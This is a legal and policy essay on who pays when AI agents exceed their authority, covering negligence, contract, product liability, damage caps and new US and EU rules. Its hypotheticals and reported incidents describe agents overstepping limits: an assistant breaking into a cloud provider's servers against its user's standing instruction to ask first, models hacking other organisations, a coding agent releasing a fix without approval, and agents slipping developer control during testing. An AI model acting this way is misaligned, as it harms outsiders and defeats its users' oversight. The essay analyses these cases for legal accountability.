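IMDA's framework is the closest fit for the purchasing agent, although it is guidance, not law. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions like deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. These audits would identify a manager who approves every contract within two seconds.

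## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority

Software limits and human approval will not catch every mistake. If the order for 1,000 seats gets past both, the firm or the seller will lose money. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the loss falls first on the server's owner, who never dealt with the agent. A court cannot make the software pay, so it has to decide which of the people and companies behind the agent should.

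The claims that can follow differ in their legal grounds and in what the claimant has to prove.

| Claim | Usual legal ground | What the claimant has to prove | What autonomy makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller against user | Contract | A contract that binds the user, a breach and a loss | Showing what the user knew or intended |
| Injured outsider against user or developer | Negligence, vicarious liability or product liability | Careless conduct, an employee's wrong or a defect in a product, and harm that resulted from it | Showing whose conduct caused the act and that anyone could have foreseen it |
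| User against vendor or developer | Contract, sometimes negligence or product liability | A broken promise, a lack of care or a defect, and a loss that the contract does not exclude | Showing that the product was faulty and not merely unpredictable |

### The seller's claim against the user

The firm usually has to honour an order its AI agent placed, unless the seller had reason to notice a mistake. A seller that loses a claim against the firm may be worse off than if it had dealt with a human buyer. Under the American Law Institute's rules, people who claim to act for someone else generally make an implied promise that they have the power to do so. If a human buyer wrongly claims authority to sign for three years, the seller can sue him personally, unless it knew he had no such authority.

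Software cannot be held to a promise that it has authority to act for a firm. If the firm did nothing to make its agent's claim of authority believable, the seller may be left arguing that the firm carelessly let its software claim authority it did not have. Courts therefore have a modest reason to hold firms to their software's statements to honest sellers, because nobody else can pay.

### An assistant that breaks into a server

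Outsiders have a harder task, because they usually have no contract with anyone involved. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, including some employed by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most thought existing law could deal with many cases, though claimants would struggle to prove their claims. They tested the law on a hypothetical case.

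Alice uses a personal assistant from a company, Y, which built it from one company's AI model and another's browser tool. She keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the assistant a link to it. Whenever she sets a new task, she tells the assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

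At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The attack causes more downtime, which costs Z money, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the assistant recognised that it would normally consult Alice, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

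Z might be able to sue Alice in contract, since she probably accepted Z's terms when she stored her document there. The working group concentrated on negligence, which would require Z and its customers to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss.

#### Duty of care

The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. But Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship between the parties. Y had no dealings with Z's other customers, and a duty to protect them might amount to a duty to everyone in the world.

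The opposing argument is that companies such as Y intend people to use their products at scale, and customers already expect them to fix security flaws. This is persuasive when a company gives software control of a browser, because the software can reach systems that belong to other people. The duty would still need a limit, and a court could confine it to the owners of systems the agent attacks and the people whose data those systems hold.

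#### Breach

The group started from what each party could control.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where this training falls short |
| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful, although the tool itself worked correctly |
| Y | Test whether the assistant follows instructions, add safeguards if it does not, and give users a way to supervise it |
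| Alice | Tell the assistant when to ask, and perhaps watch it work |
| Z | Take ordinary security measures, which it did |

One proposal was to judge Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the assistant when to ask, and could have done little more without staying up to watch it. A duty to supervise it constantly would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

Y warned in its terms that the assistant might act unexpectedly, and made Alice responsible for what it did. A warning is useful if people can act on it, as they could with "do not connect this assistant to your bank account." Alice could not have learned from Y's warning that booking a class was risky, so the warning should count for little as a precaution.

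Deciding how safe the model had to be is harder, but published tests could help. In OpenAI's tests of access barriers, a newer model looked for a way around the barriers far less often than an earlier one, which gives a court some idea of what a careful developer can achieve.

#### Causation

The model's training, Y's design, Alice's instructions or some combination might have caused the break-in. The companies hold most of the evidence and may resist disclosing it. Some members of the group thought claimants would find it nearly impossible to locate a fault in a trained model, because its behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. Others replied that courts already divide blame among several defendants and cope with missing evidence in other fields.

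The assistant's written reasoning is imperfect evidence, but it suggests that the assistant knew what Alice wanted and went ahead anyway, so better instructions from her would have changed nothing.

Unlike a human employee, the assistant can be tested by rerunning the task many times, which could provide better evidence of what caused the break-in. Suppose an expert repeats Alice's request 500 times and the assistant breaks in 12 times, but only once when the runs are repeated with a safeguard that Y had left out. The safeguard would then have prevented about 11 of every 12 break-ins, so its absence probably caused this one.

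The expert would need the same version of the model and the same settings, which Y or the developer controls. Record-keeping duties and legal presumptions in favour of claimants, which IMDA lists among the ideas for further study, would be most useful here. If Y had failed to keep the records, a court could presume that the missing safeguard mattered and leave Y to prove otherwise.

#### Foreseeability

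Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company might not have foreseen the theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would cause financial loss. So an agent's unpredictability is less of an obstacle to liability than it first appears.

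Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it. Almost any software can foreseeably cause "financial loss", but a break-in at a cloud provider is an extraordinary result of booking a class. Some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so those involved have accepted the risk. Taken literally, that argument would make every harm foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement pointless.

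Whether a break-in was foreseeable also depends on the date. The group met between March and May 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It had already heard of a real coding agent that released a software fix without approval because the engineer in charge was off work in another time zone. A developer that releases a similar agent today would find it hard to call a break-in unforeseeable, though Alice could still reasonably do so.

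### California's rule against blaming the AI

Y might argue that the assistant's own decision broke the link between Y's conduct and the harm. California has ruled out the simplest version of this argument. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) added a section to the Civil Code that, since 1 January 2026, has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

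The rule covers users as well as developers, so neither Y nor Alice could defend themselves in a California court by arguing that the assistant acted on its own. Both could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Y could argue, for example, that nobody would have expected a booking assistant to attack a server. That argument rests on much the same facts as the barred one, and judges will have to decide when a defendant is using it to get around the rule.

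Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The prohibition removes an excuse without creating a new duty, so Z would still have to prove that Y was careless or find another legal ground.

### Whether users answer for software as they do for employees

Employers are vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The claimant has to prove that the employee committed a wrong and that it was connected to the job, but not that the employer was careless. Applying this rule to AI assistants would help people such as Z's customers, who cannot see how anyone trained or supervised the assistant.

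Vicarious liability does not fit software directly, because it makes one person liable for another person's wrong. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that treating software as a tool can also hurt companies. An employer may escape liability if an employee was on a "frolic" (a venture of his own), but a company cannot use that defense for a tool. But if a court treats the software as a tool, its owner is not automatically liable for every accident it causes, and the claimant generally has to prove carelessness or a defect.

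A court could instead hold the user liable if a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. This comparison with employees is reasonable for a firm that replaces a human buyer with an AI purchasing agent, but it would be harsh on a consumer like Alice. The assistant was trying to get her into the class, so a court could find that it was working for her purposes and make her pay for the whole break-in.

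Agency law can also make a supplier liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday, which sells AI hiring software, had acted as the employers' agent and was liable for discrimination. A federal court in California allowed the claim to go forward, as Dickinson Wright notes, but did not find that Workday had discriminated. The alleged agent was Workday itself, a company, so the court did not have to treat software as a legal agent.

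*Mobley* concerns employment discrimination and would not make the vendor of the purchasing agent liable for the 1,000 seats. But a vendor that takes over part of a customer's work cannot assume that injured outsiders will sue only the customer.

### Product liability

A claimant in product liability has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but usually not that the manufacturer was careless. Product liability is closer to negligence in the United States, because many courts there judge a product's design by whether a safer one was reasonably available. US courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. Dickinson Wright notes that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. Singapore's product liability rules are narrow and do not cover losses from AI.

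The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It covers AI systems that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write the Directive into national law, and until a state does, claimants there generally cannot rely on it against a private company.

The Directive makes proof easier by allowing a court to order a company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A supplier cannot use its contract terms to avoid this liability.

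These advantages would do little to help the victims in Alice's case. Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. Z is a company, and its customers lost privacy and money, which the Directive does not cover on their own. A customer whose family photographs the assistant had erased would have a better claim. The firm that ordered 1,000 seats would have no claim under the Directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial.

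### What a customer can recover from its supplier

If the firm has to pay for the seats, it will want to recover the money from the vendor that supplied its purchasing agent. To do so, it would normally have to prove that the vendor broke a promise in their contract, and AI vendors promise very little.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide that "Customer is responsible for all activity under its account." They leave customers to decide whether an output suits their purpose and should have human review, and they offer the service "as is". Anthropic's consumer terms similarly make users responsible for "all Actions" that the service takes based on their inputs.

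According to Dickinson Wright, the updated terms of a large provider it does not name make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Anthropic's clause does not go that far, because one party's responsibility does not by itself exclude another's.

Some suppliers' terms also address agents specifically. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) announced that its marketplace terms make customers responsible for the actions of outside tools they have authorised. According to Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed AI suppliers' terms, OpenAI's business agreement states that it creates no agency relationship. Such a clause makes it harder for a customer to claim that the supplier owed it loyalty.

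#### Damage caps

The limit on damages matters more than the wording on responsibility. Anthropic's commercial terms bar either side from recovering lost profits, revenue or data, and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Reworked, a publication about workplace technology, reports that the major providers typically use the same cap.

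If the purchasing agent's vendor uses such a cap and charges the firm $500 a month, the firm could recover at most $6,000, about 1.4% of the $432,000 it wasted. The vendor could not easily pass a larger loss on to the model developer, because their contract probably contains a similar cap.

Caps do not bind outsiders such as Z, who never agreed to them. Anthropic promises to cover outsiders' claims against its customers only when those claims concern intellectual property. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims arising from use that violates its usage policy, and the cap does not apply to that promise.

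If a customer's agent broke into a server, Anthropic could argue that this was a prohibited use and that the customer must pay without limit. The customer would reply that it never chose to use the software that way, and might point out that its promise to pay does not cover Anthropic's own violations of law. A business that gives agents wide access should settle who would pay in such a case before it signs.

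Courts often refuse to enforce caps for fraud or deliberate harm, and some countries restrict unfair disclaimers. The firm of 100 people can rarely change a large developer's standard terms. It has a better chance with a small vendor, which might accept a higher cap for purchases that exceed limits the firm has entered in the software. It can also bargain with sellers. In one of IMDA's examples, a company that reviews its agents' purchases every week negotiates a right to cancel them within that week.

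#### Insurance

If each year one firm in 1,000 lost $432,000 to a mistaken order by its own software, the average annual cost would be $432 per firm. A firm might be willing to pay a premium somewhat above $432 to insure against a loss that could close it. It would first have to check that the policy covered such mistakes, because insurance against criminal hackers may not.

Insurers may find these risks hard to price because they have little experience with them and many policyholders may use the same model. A faulty update could make thousands of purchasing agents order too much in the same week, whereas fires rarely destroy thousands of unrelated offices at once. The IMDA group left insurance for future work.

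### Moves to hold developers responsible

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including exaggerated claims about how safe or accurate an AI product is. The FTC could act against a vendor that knowingly made a false promise that its purchasing agent would never exceed a budget, but this power might not help a firm whose vendor had promised nothing.

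Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act, which he released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would give the FTC a larger role. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) explains that the Act would give agents fiduciary duties to consumers. It could therefore apply to a vendor that secretly favoured sellers who paid it.

#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

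Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

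Hawley argues that agents are products and that companies that make faulty products should pay for the harm. But the bill does not impose strict liability, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable even if its agent did serious damage.

It is less clear when users would be liable. If "recklessly" describes what the agent did, Alice might be liable because she knowingly ran an assistant that acted recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley said before the bill was introduced that users would be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. On that reading, Alice would not be liable. Congress should specify which reading applies, because the first would also require courts to decide whether software can be reckless.

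The bill had not yet passed on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Even if the bill passes, it will cover hacking but not mistaken purchases.

#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than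 80 times during testing.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That response might help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but it weakens any argument that the attack was unforeseeable, since a company can prepare for a problem its whole industry knows about.

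The state wants the court to change how OpenAI works, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. Those penalties would punish OpenAI but not compensate Hugging Face. No court had ruled on the claims as of the day after filing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI built the models, designed the tests and ran the agents, so there is no customer or vendor to share the blame. A victory for California would therefore give little guidance on how to divide a loss among Alice, Y and the model developer.

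Two other lawsuits may develop the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under the same California computer statute that Amazon relied on when it failed to stop Perplexity in August. The nonprofit's argument on access looks stronger than Amazon's, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. Florida's June lawsuit pleads both negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That lawsuit concerns ChatGPT's effect on users rather than the actions of agents, but it could test whether strict liability applies to AI models at all.

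### Strict liability or fault

If Alice, Y and the developer had all taken reasonable care, a negligence claim would fail and the loss would fall on Z and its customers, who gained nothing from the assistant and could do little to control it. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if the company took reasonable care.

Some members of the IMDA group saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of fault, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. Others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous in this sense. The comparison seems weak for an agent that can only read price lists and much stronger for one that can break into a server.

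#### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Suppose people use Y's assistant for 10 million tasks a year, and one task in a million leads to a break-in that costs outsiders $500,000. The total loss is $5 million a year, or 50 cents per task. If the developer could halve the number of break-ins by spending $1 million a year on better training, it would prevent $2.5 million of losses. Having users watch every task for ten minutes instead would cost about $33 million if their time was worth $20 an hour, so the developer should act first.

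The order for 1,000 seats is different because the firm knows how many people it employs and can set a quantity limit in a minute, while the developer knows nothing about the firm. Making the developer pay for every wrong order would weaken the firm's reason to set that limit. Who should bear the loss therefore depends on the kind of mistake, even when the same software makes both kinds.

#### Who can pay

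A large developer can usually pay more than Alice. Y may be a start-up with few assets, so a judgment against Y alone could be worthless. The IMDA group considered making several companies liable to the victim at once, or having one pay first and then recover shares from the others. Either approach would spare victims from investigating the supply chain, although the companies might still spend years arguing over it.

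Paying first is risky for Y if the developer's contract caps what Y can recover at 12 months' fees. The developer might then pay only a fraction of the loss, even if it was best placed to prevent the break-in. A legislature that made Y pay first should therefore stop such caps from limiting Y's claim for the developer's share and require Y to carry insurance.

#### What happens to use

In the example, strict liability would add about 50 cents to the cost of a task, so a user who values the assistant at only 20 cents more than its price would stop using it. That is a good result, because each task costs other people 50 cents on average. Under a negligence rule, if everyone has taken reasonable care, that user would keep using it and outsiders would bear the cost.

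Opponents fear that companies will withdraw useful products if they cannot estimate what they might owe. This is a serious concern when one break-in could expose millions of documents. IMDA mentions capping the total owed, or limiting liability by how many steps separate the victim from the agent. A cap on the total seems better, because a one-step limit might compensate Z but leave out the victims of identity theft, who are probably less able to bear the loss.

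Strict liability still gives companies a reason to be careful, because a company that halves its break-ins also roughly halves what it pays. The objection that it treats careful and careless companies alike is true only after an accident. The worry that users will become careless is more convincing, but a court can reduce the problem by making users pay when they give reckless instructions or switch off safeguards.

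There is a good case for strict liability when an agent breaks into an outsider's system or destroys their data, because the company that sells the agent for profit can spread the cost across its customers, and the victim had no chance to negotiate. Capping liability and requiring insurance would make the company's burden more predictable.

Mistaken purchases between businesses do not need such a rule. The firm and the seller can each check the order, and the firm's contract with its AI vendor can allocate any remaining loss. The law should still let the firm recover from a vendor that failed to enforce a limit as promised. If the vendor's control was supposed to cap spending at $50,000 but the firm ends up with a $480,000 bill, refunding $6,000 in fees is not an adequate remedy.
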